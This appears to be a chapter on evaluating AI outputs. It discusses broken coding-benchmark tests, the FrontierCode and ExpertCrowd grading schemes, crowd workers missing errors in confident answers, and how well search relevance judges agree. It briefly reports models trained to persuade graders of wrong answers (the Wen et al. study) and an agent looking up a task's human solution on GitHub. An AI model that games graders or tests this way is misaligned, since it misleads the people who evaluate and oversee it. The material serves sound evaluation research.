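### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also be too strict. In the emoji task, the tests call a function named sliceGraphemeClusters. The issue gives that name, so the tests are fair. If it didn't, a programmer might write a correct function, name it sliceVisibleCharacters, and fail all 26 tests.

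*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which the company had released in August 2024. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions.

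Whale Alert's news summary *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is 'contaminated'* (2026) reports that 35.5% of the audited tasks required specific function names that the instructions did not mention, and another 18.8% tested features unrelated to the issue.

These percentages amount to about 82 faulty tasks out of 500. A model that solved every other task and never guessed a hidden requirement would score about 84%, so a model at 80.9% had little room to improve through better programming alone. It might still score higher by reproducing fixes from its training data. The issues and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the human fixes exactly. A model that has memorized a fix has also memorized the function name, so it will pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail.

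METR's maintainers found the tests at fault on only one issue in 27, but this doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding, because the two studies used different samples and asked different questions. OpenAI deliberately looked at tasks that good models kept failing, which are the most likely to have faulty tests. METR's sample included failures by older models, most of which were probably ordinary mistakes. OpenAI asked whether a test could reject a working solution, while METR asked whether a maintainer would merge the particular change that had failed.

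OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but later audited that too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Five experienced software engineers then independently reviewed each one, while a researcher judged them using AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code. The engineers found 249 of the 731 tasks broken, and the researcher found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

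The tasks had four kinds of fault. Some tests demanded details of the solution that the instructions did not specify. Some instructions omitted whole requirements that the tests enforced, and others pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Finally, some tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The experienced engineers identified this last fault as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice as often as the agent-assisted review, which did so in 4.1%.

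If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have earned at least about 10 points on broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Weak tests could explain some of those passes, and remembered solutions or lucky guesses could explain the rest. Some problems therefore raise the score while others lower it, and these errors may not cancel out or affect every model equally.

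Many of these faults arise because the tests were written to check one particular solution. A programmer who writes tests for a pull request can discuss anything unclear with the maintainers, but the benchmark applies those tests to solutions the programmer never imagined. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail: the results of any audits, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on the tasks that survive the audits. The second score would be especially useful for SWE-Bench Pro, since it would show how much of the rise to 80.3% took place on sound tasks.

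### FrontierCode and the maintainer's standards

Auditing tests can make them fairer, but even fair tests don't measure most of what METR's maintainers objected to. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, tried to build a benchmark that covers those objections. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the developers listed what they would require of a change before merging it. Unit tests check some of these criteria, and rubrics and other automatic checks cover others, such as style and whether the change stays in scope.

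The maintainers marked some criteria as blocking, which means that they would refuse the change outright if it failed even one. The score follows from this:

score = 0, if the change fails any blocking criterion

score = credit earned / credit available, otherwise

The credit depends on how the maintainers weighted each criterion. A change with a serious bug gets 0 even if it is very well written. One that meets every blocking criterion but has clumsy tests might get 0.8. On the four-level scale, a 0 corresponds to a C or a D, and the scores above it roughly separate Bs from As.

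Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives (bad solutions that pass) than on SWE-Bench Pro. Elsewhere they apply the 81% to all classification errors, so it is unclear exactly what the figure measures. When they launched the benchmark in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released on 27 October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that a good programmer would infer. For example, the instructions may describe a bug in one part of the code when a neighbouring part has the same bug. A thorough programmer would fix both, but a test based only on the instructions would pass a change that fixed only the bug they describe.

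The maintainers also had to improve on the human answers. In 80% of the tasks, their reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and in one case an automated audit found a security hole in the merged code. This makes METR's 68% less surprising, because some of the human changes that its maintainers rejected may have had faults that the first reviewer missed.

These are the latest scores. Cognition published most of them at the launch. Those for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon are from Anthropic's comparison of 9 November, as reported by Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*:

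| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% |

Fable's lead over Carbon may partly reflect their settings, because Fable ran at very high effort and Carbon at medium effort. More effort doesn't always help, though. Franzen notes that Fable did worse at its maximum setting than at the one below, at an average cost of $44.70 per task.

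The 49.1% is Fable's average score, not the share of its changes that a maintainer would merge. A change that fails a blocking criterion scores 0 and no change can score more than 1, so the share of changes that clear every blocking criterion is at least as high as the average score. Fable therefore met all the maintainers' absolute requirements on at least about half of its attempts. The tasks were much larger than those in METR's 2026 study.

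The maintainers wrote their criteria in advance and do not read each model's change, so a change with a new kind of fault could meet every criterion and still be one they would reject. METR's method would be a good way to measure how often this happens. Maintainers could review a sample of passing changes, mixed with human ones, without knowing which were which.

Artificial Analysis, an independent company, also runs the benchmark. Its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* uses 132 FrontierCode tasks with three attempts at each, and gives zero to any attempt in which the agent looked up the solution. This is a risk with open-source tasks. In METR's 2025 study, the agent found the human solution on GitHub several times, and the researchers had to discard those attempts.

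*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) guards more directly against both kinds of faulty test. Working engineers wrote its 100 tasks, and some criteria again represent things a maintainer would refuse to merge. Before release, each grader had to give full marks to the reference solution and none to the unchanged code. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader also had to classify alternative, lazy and adversarial solutions written for this purpose. These can reveal whether a test is so strict that it rejects valid alternatives or so weak that it accepts lazy solutions.

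Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on this benchmark and 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0. Both give partial credit and enforce requirements that a maintainer would insist on, so the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks and the detailed criteria. Both are also weighted towards difficult work, so neither score is a good estimate of how many everyday changes a maintainer would accept.

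## What do crowd workers miss when a task needs specialist knowledge?

METR's maintainers knew the code they were judging, but most paid graders take whatever task comes next. A crowd worker may go from a recipe to a question about inheritance tax within a few minutes. To grade the tax answer properly, the worker would have to find the rule, check that it is still in force and work out how it applies to the case. That could easily take half an hour, but the job may pay for only two minutes.

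A worker who can't judge the content still has to enter a grade, so the grade will depend on what a reader can see in two minutes: whether the answer stays on the subject, reads well, sounds confident and has a tidy layout. These are reasonable guides when people write the answers, because someone who knows tax law usually writes about it more clearly and confidently than someone who doesn't. If 80% of polished answers are right and only 40% of clumsy ones are, a grader who knows no law can do fairly well by accepting the polished answers and rejecting the rest.

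Instruction tuning makes polish a weaker sign of correctness, because a tuned model's answers are polished whether or not they are right. A grader who judges by polish will accept nearly all of them, and the grades will contain almost no information about which answers are right.

### High ratings for imitation models

In 2023, many people in the industry believed that a small open model could nearly match ChatGPT if developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitation models from GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA. They used up to 150 million tokens of text, much of it ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online.

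They then hired 71 workers on Mechanical Turk to compare the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts. A worker saw an instruction and two answers in random order, without the models' names, and chose the better one or called them equal. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority view counted. The workers earned about $15 an hour, and the ratings cost about $5,000. The workers rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

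The benchmark results were very different from the human ratings. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before the imitation training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The 7-billion-parameter version fell from 17 to 10. Scores on exam questions and programming problems did not improve either. Adding more imitation data left the human ratings roughly flat and did not improve the benchmark scores, but starting from a larger base model raised both.

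The imitation models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base LLaMA did the same 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. That nearly matched ChatGPT's own consistency, since a second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 judged that 57% of the base model's answers had an authoritative tone, compared with 98% of the imitation model's.

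Gudibande and colleagues conclude that workers without expertise or much time can miss factual errors in confident, well-organised answers. This is probably right, but the 70% alone doesn't prove it. The ratings and the benchmarks covered different tasks, and some of the 255 prompts may have asked for advice or ideas, on which an imitation model could really have been as good as ChatGPT. Having specialists regrade the same pairs would have shown whether the workers missed errors. The 70% also counts ties in the imitation model's favour, and a worker who can't tell which of two technical answers is correct may sensibly call them equal.

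Before the comparison, the researchers removed all prompts that were about programming or not in English, because crowd workers could not reliably review them. Wang and colleagues had ruled out crowd workers for similar reasons. In a sample of 50 requests from the shared conversations, 16% were about programming and 14% were not in English, so the filter may have excluded nearly a third of what people ask for, but it would have kept technical questions written in plain English.

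### Four wrong statements about REINFORCE

One question that Gudibande and colleagues print with both answers is "How does actor critic improve over REINFORCE?" Both are methods of reinforcement learning, which can also train a program to play a game. REINFORCE lets the program play a whole game, then makes each move it chose more likely, in proportion to the total reward G. The change to the program's parameters θ for a move a in position s is

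Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of choosing that move, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the move more likely, and α sets the step size.

Suppose the program usually scores about 100 from some position, and one move has just led to a score of 104 and another to 98. REINFORCE makes both moves more likely by almost the same amount, so the program needs many games to clearly favour the better one. Actor-critic methods add a second component, the critic, which learns to predict the score from each position. In the version ChatGPT's answer describes, learning depends on the difference between the actual score and the prediction. If the critic predicts 100, the two moves count as +4 and −2, and the program immediately starts to favour the better one.

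ChatGPT explains this mostly correctly. The imitation model's answer has the same form, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but all four differences are wrong. According to the list, REINFORCE has a separate critic for each action and relies on the critic's estimate (it has no critic), uses a separate actor for each action (it has one), and learns "the policy and actor separately" (they are the same thing).

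A careful reader could notice one of these errors without any training, because the answer's opening sentence uses "actor" and "policy" as two names for one component. To reject the rest, a grader mainly needs to know that standard REINFORCE has no critic, and with that knowledge it takes only a few seconds. A grader without it would have to learn the basics of the subject first, and would probably give the answer an A or a B on the four-level scale instead of the C it deserves.

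### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of confidence directly. They gave five models product descriptions to write, news articles to summarise and practical questions to answer. Hidden instructions told the models to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers from the platform Prolific, who did not see these instructions, checked the answers for factual and other errors. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The figures below leave out answers in which the model refused the request:

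| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The cautious answers had the fewest errors, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the workers reported the most errors in them. In the assertive answers, the workers reported less than a tenth as many errors as the researchers found.

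The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could easily be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is unlikely to be. Majority voting may explain part of that gap. Hosking and colleagues generally recorded the most common verdict on each answer, so an error that only one worker in four noticed would go unrecorded.

Carelessness is not a good explanation, because when the researchers sometimes included an answer to a completely different request in an earlier part of the study, workers gave it the lower rating over 97% of the time. But they also marked these answers as factually wrong more often, though a true statement about sloe gin is still true when the question was about something else. A bad overall impression seems to have made workers judge the facts more harshly, and a good impression presumably makes them more lenient.

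The instructions told workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But the job paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time they had to read the request and check both answers for seven kinds of error. Workers can spot a refusal or a repeated sentence that quickly, and they agreed very well about refusals, but three minutes is rarely enough to verify a list of product features.

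When another group of workers gave each answer a single overall score, factual errors lowered the score far less than refusals did. So even an error that some workers can find may barely affect a model's average rating.

### Three minutes for a story and ten for a program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave human graders strict time limits on tasks with known correct answers. For the reading task, they used 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The freelancers had three minutes per question to look at a text, two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them, and decide which answer was correct. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read. Ten computer science or electronics students who knew Python judged programs. They had ten minutes for each program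 and could run it on their own tests.

The graders judged outputs from a model before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading questions, the reward came from one of two reward models, which had learned from human judgements of similar arguments or from Arena votes. For the programs, it depended on passing the two easiest tests. The training hardly improved the share of correct outputs, but graders approved many more of the wrong ones:

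| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Lack of effort doesn't explain the rise. Wen and colleagues paid twice as much for a correct decision about a text as for an incorrect one, and readers used nearly the full three minutes throughout. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the later model and wrote slightly more tests for them.

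The programmers' tests were too simple. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs, while the benchmark had about 34 tests per problem. One program from the later model passed all of a grader's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but the grader rejected it because it failed their first test. The later model also wrote more tangled code, which made errors harder to find by reading.

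Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that major bugs made the original paper's training unrealistic. For the reading questions, the code gave the model only about the first tenth of an average text, so the model often lacked the information to answer and could earn reward only by arguing well for a guess. When they fixed the problems in one of the three experiments, they found no support for the original claim.

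This is a serious objection to the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. It matters less for the experiment's findings about graders, who still saw real outputs and approved many wrong ones. Even before the reinforcement learning, they approved 41% to 47% of wrong answers to reading questions, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. The questions required no special knowledge, so the readers' main problem was time. The programmers had relevant knowledge, but ten minutes was often too little for them. Paying the same people to work longer would probably help with both tasks.

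### When the web is not enough

Extra time helps graders less when they don't know the field well enough to use it. In 2023, Rein, Hou and colleagues published GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a search engine. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page that tracks models' scores on the hardest of these questions, reports 65% accuracy for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access.

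The questions have four options, so guessing alone would get 25%. If people guess evenly whenever they don't know, and k is the share of questions they can really answer, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

This gives a k of about 53% for the experts and 12% for the non-experts, so a clever non-expert with a browser could work out the answer to about one question in eight. These questions are an extreme case because their writers tried to make them hard to answer by searching. Anyone can find the answers to plenty of other specialist questions. Grading also differs from answering because the grader sees a proposed answer and perhaps the reasoning behind it. That can make checking easier, but in the experiment with the reading questions, the model's arguments often misled people.

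Specialist graders can be wrong too, since the experts scored 65% on these questions. Artificial Analysis reports on the same page that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, so a specialist who disagrees with that model about one of the questions should check again before marking its answer wrong.

### Disagreement about kindness

Crowd workers and specialists can also disagree on questions that have no factual answer to look up. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another tries to help. Three communication experts and several groups of crowd workers judged the replies on 21 questions, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions.

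The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. (The paper's discussion gives the second figure as 0.20 in one place, but 0.33 is the median of the published figures for the 21 questions.) The real difference may be larger, because Kumar and colleagues compared the crowd with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's ratings and so easier to agree with.

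The crowd workers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, a supporter replied to an unhappy partner with "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats the partner's trouble as something everybody has. One of four crowd workers agreed, while the others thought it validated the partner's emotions, encouraged the partner to say more, or showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that untrained people give supporters credit for meaning well, while experts judge the words.

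One group of crowd workers had an hour of training before rating whether a reply explored the other person's feelings, but they still agreed with experts less than the experts agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.51, against 0.74 to 0.84). When the same group rated whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, their kappa with the experts was 0.70, higher than that of any pair of experts. It seems that most people can recognise warmth, but that judging whether a question really invites someone to talk takes more skill.

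The experts were not necessarily right whenever the two groups differed. For some of the conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated how understood or cared for they felt. On six of nine questions, the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd and the people seeking support both gave inflated ratings out of politeness. They may be right, but if a reply is meant to make a particular person feel better, that person's opinion is hard to dismiss. The experts were better at judging whether a reply met a professional standard, so a developer training a counsellor needs to decide whether to measure that or how the person receiving the reply feels.

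### Where crowds match experts

The best-known case for crowd workers long predates instruction-tuned models. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues collected 21,690 labels on Mechanical Turk for $25.82 and compared them with labels from experts. One of the five tasks was to rate the emotions in newspaper headlines. On average, it took the combined ratings of four workers to agree with the experts as well as another expert did. Two workers were enough for anger and nine for surprise, but even ten were not enough for fear.

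In another task, workers decided whether "president" in a sentence meant the head of a company, the president of the United States or the head of another country. The majority of ten workers differed from the official label on only one of 177 sentences, which was about the Egyptian president visiting Libya. The official label wrongly classified him as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers disagreed with it.

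Combining votes works well when each worker is more often right than wrong and they make different mistakes. If five workers are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right 84% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 32% of the time, and adding workers lowers that further. A confident error in a technical answer probably makes workers wrong more often than right. It also makes their mistakes less independent, because they all read the same fluent sentence.

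Snow and colleagues improved on simple voting by giving more weight to more accurate workers. In the simplest version, a worker with accuracy a has a vote worth

log(a / (1 − a))

If each worker's vote is weighted by the natural log of their odds of being right, a worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The first worker therefore outvotes five of the second, and a worker who only guesses has no influence. Using a fuller version of this method, Snow and colleagues raised accuracy by about four percentage points in a task on whether one sentence follows from another. The weights came from sentences that experts had already labelled, so the method still needs specialists, but less of their time. It can give more weight to a worker who happens to know logic, but it can't help if none of the workers do.

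Snow and colleagues chose tasks that they thought non-experts could do naturally or learn. This is a fair way to show that crowds can be useful, but it means the results don't extend to soldier formulas or programs.

Many requests to modern models are just as ordinary, and crowds still grade those well. *LIMA* (2023), which tuned a model on only 1,000 examples, asked people which of two answers they preferred. The published examples include advice for the parent of a bright six-year-old who is bored by other children, and a recipe for shakshuka. On 50 shared comparisons, with half a point if only one grader called a tie, agreement was 82% among crowd workers, 81% between crowd workers and the authors, and 78% among the authors.

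With 50 comparisons, each of these figures has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, so there is no sign that the researchers were better or worse judges than the crowd. The workers were also not a random selection, since the researchers had kept those with the highest agreement in trial tasks. But the result is plausible, because people can judge which of two recipes is clearer without specialist training, and the *LIMA* researchers presumably had no special knowledge of cooking.

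### What screening and pay can change

Researchers usually screen crowd workers for diligence. Gudibande and colleagues required at least 100 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate, and Hosking and colleagues required a 100% approval rate and English as a native language. The approvals come from earlier clients, who often hire crowds because they can't check thousands of labels themselves. A worker who reliably gives plausible grades to legal answers could therefore have a perfect approval rate without knowing any law.

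A trial on the actual task, like the one for *HELM Instruct*, can screen workers better. For logic tasks, researchers could include a fluent mistranslation of a formula and reject everyone who accepts it. Few people would pass, and those who did would be specialists who happened to be on a crowd platform.

Higher pay mainly lets crowd workers spend more time on each output. That would probably help with facts that anyone can look up, and with long texts, where the shortage of time was obvious. A bonus for accuracy can only help if the researcher already knows some of the correct grades, and it can't make workers recognise an error in a subject they have never studied.

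Crowd workers can also paste the request and the answers into a chatbot and copy its grade, which they couldn't do in 2008. Nobody can easily tell how many do this, because the grade looks the same either way. The usual attention checks wouldn't reveal it, since a good chatbot would detect a misplaced answer at least as reliably as a person.

Crowd workers who copy a language model's answers might even produce better grades. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared crowd workers and language models with human coders on texts from 14 papers. The average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.199 for crowd workers and 0.329 for models, and the models were closer to the human coders in 11 of the 14 papers. On GPQA questions, a worker who copied the best model's answer would do far better than one who searched the web.

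Researchers who pay for human judgement need to know whether the workers got their answers from a chatbot. If three workers consult the same chatbot, their three votes amount to one. If that chatbot is also the model under test, it may be grading its own answer. And if researchers use these grades to check how well a model judge agrees with people, they will find high agreement because both sets of grades came from models.

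### Paying professionals

By 2026, AI laboratories were often paying professionals for their judgement. PYMNTS reported pay of $400 an hour for attorneys, about 27 times what Gudibande and colleagues paid their crowd workers. Several of the newest programming evaluations also relied on professional programmers, including METR's four maintainers, the developers who wrote FrontierCode and the engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro for OpenAI.

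Spending the same money on a larger crowd may not replace the attorney. Suppose each of 27 workers has a 10% chance of noticing a legal error and a 5% chance of objecting to a sound answer. A majority of them would almost never notice the same error. If a single objection were enough, the group would catch 94% of the errors but also object to 75% of the sound answers, so the attorney would still have to read most of the answers.

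Using professionals for everything would be wasteful, though. At a minute per output, grading all 2,016 outputs in the Self-Instruct evaluation would cost about $500 at the crowd rate and about $13,400 at the attorneys' rate. If only a fifth of the outputs needed a specialist, splitting the work between crowd workers and specialists would cost about $3,100. The specialists' share would probably cost more, since checking a contract or a program usually takes longer than a minute.

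To split the work, someone must decide in advance which tasks need a specialist. Crowd workers can't always do this themselves, because an answer like the one about REINFORCE may give them no reason to think they have missed anything. Sorting tasks by subject is a start. Gudibande and colleagues removed the programming prompts, but they could have sent them to programmers instead. Even so, a filter for code would leave the REINFORCE question with the crowd. It is better to ask, for each task, what a grader would have to know to recognise a wrong answer that reads well.

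## Must the grader be the task's author, or will another specialist do?

When a task needs a specialist grader, its author is an obvious candidate, but authors are few and often busy. Whether another specialist can replace the author depends on what the author knows that the other specialist doesn't.

For *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics* (2016), Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues asked people at a university what they were searching for on the web. One wanted to know what led to the recession that began in 2008, and said that pages describing only the recession itself were not relevant. An economist couldn't have guessed this restriction from the question alone, but would be more likely than the person asking to notice a mistake about mortgage lending.

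Researchers who evaluate search engines need people to judge which documents are relevant to a query, but they can rarely get the query's author to judge them all. They have therefore tested how much the author's knowledge matters.

### Judges who wrote the query and judges who did not

Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three groups of judges. Gold judges had written the search topics and were experts in the task. Silver judges were equally expert but had not written any of the topics, and bronze judges were neither topic writers nor experts. The groups often disagreed about which documents were relevant. The search engines' scores and rankings also changed slightly but consistently depending on which group judged the documents. Gold and silver judgements produced similar rankings, while the ranking from bronze judgements differed more.

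Two versions of the paper's abstract draw different conclusions from this. The one that lists Bailey first warns that bronze judges "may not be able to substitute" for experts, while the one under the names of Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008) says they may, "with some caution". Both favour gold judges. The difference in wording is understandable, because a small change in scores can decide a comparison between two nearly equal engines but does no harm when one is far better. The bronze judges were researchers taking part in the evaluation, so they were probably more motivated than most crowd workers.

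The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the best-known test of changing judges. It used topics from TREC, its series of workshops where research groups try their search engines on the same topics and documents. For each of 48 topics from the fourth workshop, three assessors independently judged whether documents were relevant. The topic's author was the primary assessor, and the other two judged a sample of the same documents. NIST used 14 assessors in all.

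The usual measure of agreement in this field is overlap:

overlap = documents that both judges call relevant / documents that at least one judge calls relevant

If two assessors each pick 100 documents and 62 are on both lists, the overlap is 62/138, or 0.45. On the TREC topics, the overlap between pairs of assessors ranged from 0.42 to 0.49, so an assessor typically rejected more than a third of the documents that another had accepted.

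The rankings of the search engines hardly changed. Voorhees (1998), who ran the study and published it again in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), compared them with Kendall's tau. For n systems,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

where C is the number of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average across the different sets of judgements was 0.938, according to NIST. At that level, changing the judges reverses the order of about three pairs of systems in a hundred.

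### Why the ranking survives

A judge who is stricter about everything hardly affects the ranking, as with the two Self-Instruct graders. The order can change only if a judge prefers one system's documents to another's, and on most topics such preferences are largely accidental.

Suppose that replacing the judge shifts the gap between two systems by about 0.10 on a typical topic, sometimes favouring one system and sometimes the other. Averaged over 48 topics, the shift shrinks to about 0.10/√48, or 0.014. A shift of that size will almost never reverse a true gap of 0.05, but it will reverse a gap of 0.01 about a quarter of the time.

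Averaging over topics cancels out judges' preferences only if those preferences differ from topic to topic. If bronze judges give one system an extra 0.03 on every topic, perhaps because its documents repeat the words of the query, the average is still 0.03 too high whether there are 48 topics or 4,800. Crowd workers who reward confident prose cause the same problem. Specialists probably have fewer biases of this kind, so replacing the author with another specialist should do less harm than replacing either with a crowd. The ranking by gold and silver judges in 2008 fits this.

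Stable rankings are little help to someone who needs to know whether a particular answer is acceptable, or what share of a model's answers are acceptable.

### Four grades and no explanation

Assessors can learn a good deal about what the author wanted from some TREC topics. Topics from the fourth workshop had only a short description, but Voorhees also used topics from the sixth, which averaged 2.6 words in the title, 20 in the description and 65 in an additional section called the narrative. Many requests to a language model come with much less detail.

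*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study on a 2019 TREC collection whose judging task is closer to grading model outputs. Its queries average 8.3 words and have no description or narrative. The documents are passages of about 30 words, which judges rate as perfectly relevant, highly relevant, related or non-relevant. Eight academics in the field re-judged the passages, two per topic.

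The overlap fell to 0.15. If two judges each picked 100 passages, that would mean only 26 in common. Yet tau was 0.897, so only about one pair of systems in twenty changed places. (Parry and colleagues list an overlap of 0.36 and a tau of 0.890 for Voorhees's study. The topics from the sixth workshop may explain why these are lower than the figures for the fourth.)

The missing descriptions probably account for some of the fall in overlap, but the passages, the scale and the judges had also changed. The evidence that descriptions help is mixed. Wakeling and colleagues had people judge relevance for their own search topics and for other people's, using a three-part description of each topic and a two-way choice, relevant or not. Judges who hadn't written a topic usually knew less about it and took longer, but they agreed well with its author. However, Wakeling and colleagues also cite an experiment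 on legal documents in which more detailed descriptions did not make judges more reliable.

In another cited result from the same legal setting, people without legal training gave better judgements than lawyers, so a professional title doesn't prove that someone will grade well. A lawyer may apply a stricter or broader idea of relevance than the one in the instructions, while a layperson just follows them.

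Tau was high across all systems in the 2019 collection, but a few systems still changed rank substantially. Parry and colleagues found that certain systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, often dropped several places under the new judgements. The researchers suspect that years of development on the same test have fitted some systems to the original judges' opinions. A model tuned on one author's grades could likewise become fitted to that author's opinions, and only a different grader would notice.

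Parry and colleagues also scored their human judges as if they were search engines, comparing how they would have ranked the passages with the original judgements. They put a reasonable upper limit at about 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the best systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80. A score above that limit may only mean that a system has learned one person's taste. The grades of a task's author have the same limitation when the request is open to several readings, because another reasonable person could have written the same words and wanted something else.

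Relevance depends mostly on what somebody wanted, and a relevant passage can still be factually wrong. These experiments are therefore better evidence about replacing the task's author than about grading that requires verifying difficult content.

### How often professionals agree

Professionals who do have to verify the content also disagree often. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work. Other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. Pairs of these graders agreed 71% of the time, almost the same as the 72% for the students and researchers who compared answers in *How Far Can Camels Go?*. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement.

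The professionals who graded *GDPval* agreed no better than students, but they had harder material, such as a full report or a set of slides. Two good accountants can reasonably differ about which of two sound reports is better. METR's maintainers likewise turned down about a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged. In OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 physicians helped write criteria for answers to 5,000 medical conversations, and physicians sometimes disagreed even when judging a single written criterion.

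A disagreement between the author and another specialist isn't by itself a reason to prefer the author's grade, because two outside specialists might have disagreed just as often. To find out what the author adds, a researcher has to compare how often the author and a specialist agree with how often two specialists agree when both have seen the same instructions. If the two rates are close, the author had little private knowledge that affected the grades.

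### Mathematicians grading their own problems

In research mathematics, very few people can judge an answer. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions that had come up in their own work. They had already solved each one, with a proof of roughly five pages or less, but had not posted the solutions. They kept the answers encrypted while others tried the questions on AI systems.

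They gave no grading scheme in this first round. They concluded that a human expert had to assess each answer, because a question can have several valid proofs or counterexamples and comparing an answer with the author's is not enough.

A few months later, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, added formal grading. Mathematicians contributed ten new problems and suggested people who could referee the answers. The organisers recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, and ran four AI systems themselves. Two or three referees read each of the 39 solutions, under random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave it one of four ratings:

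- essentially flawless
- requires minor revisions
- requires major revisions
- should be rejected.

Solutions with either of the top two ratings passed, much like counting an A or a B as acceptable on the four-level scale. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The best rating on two others was "major revisions", and no system made substantial progress on the last, a geometry problem by Larry Guth.

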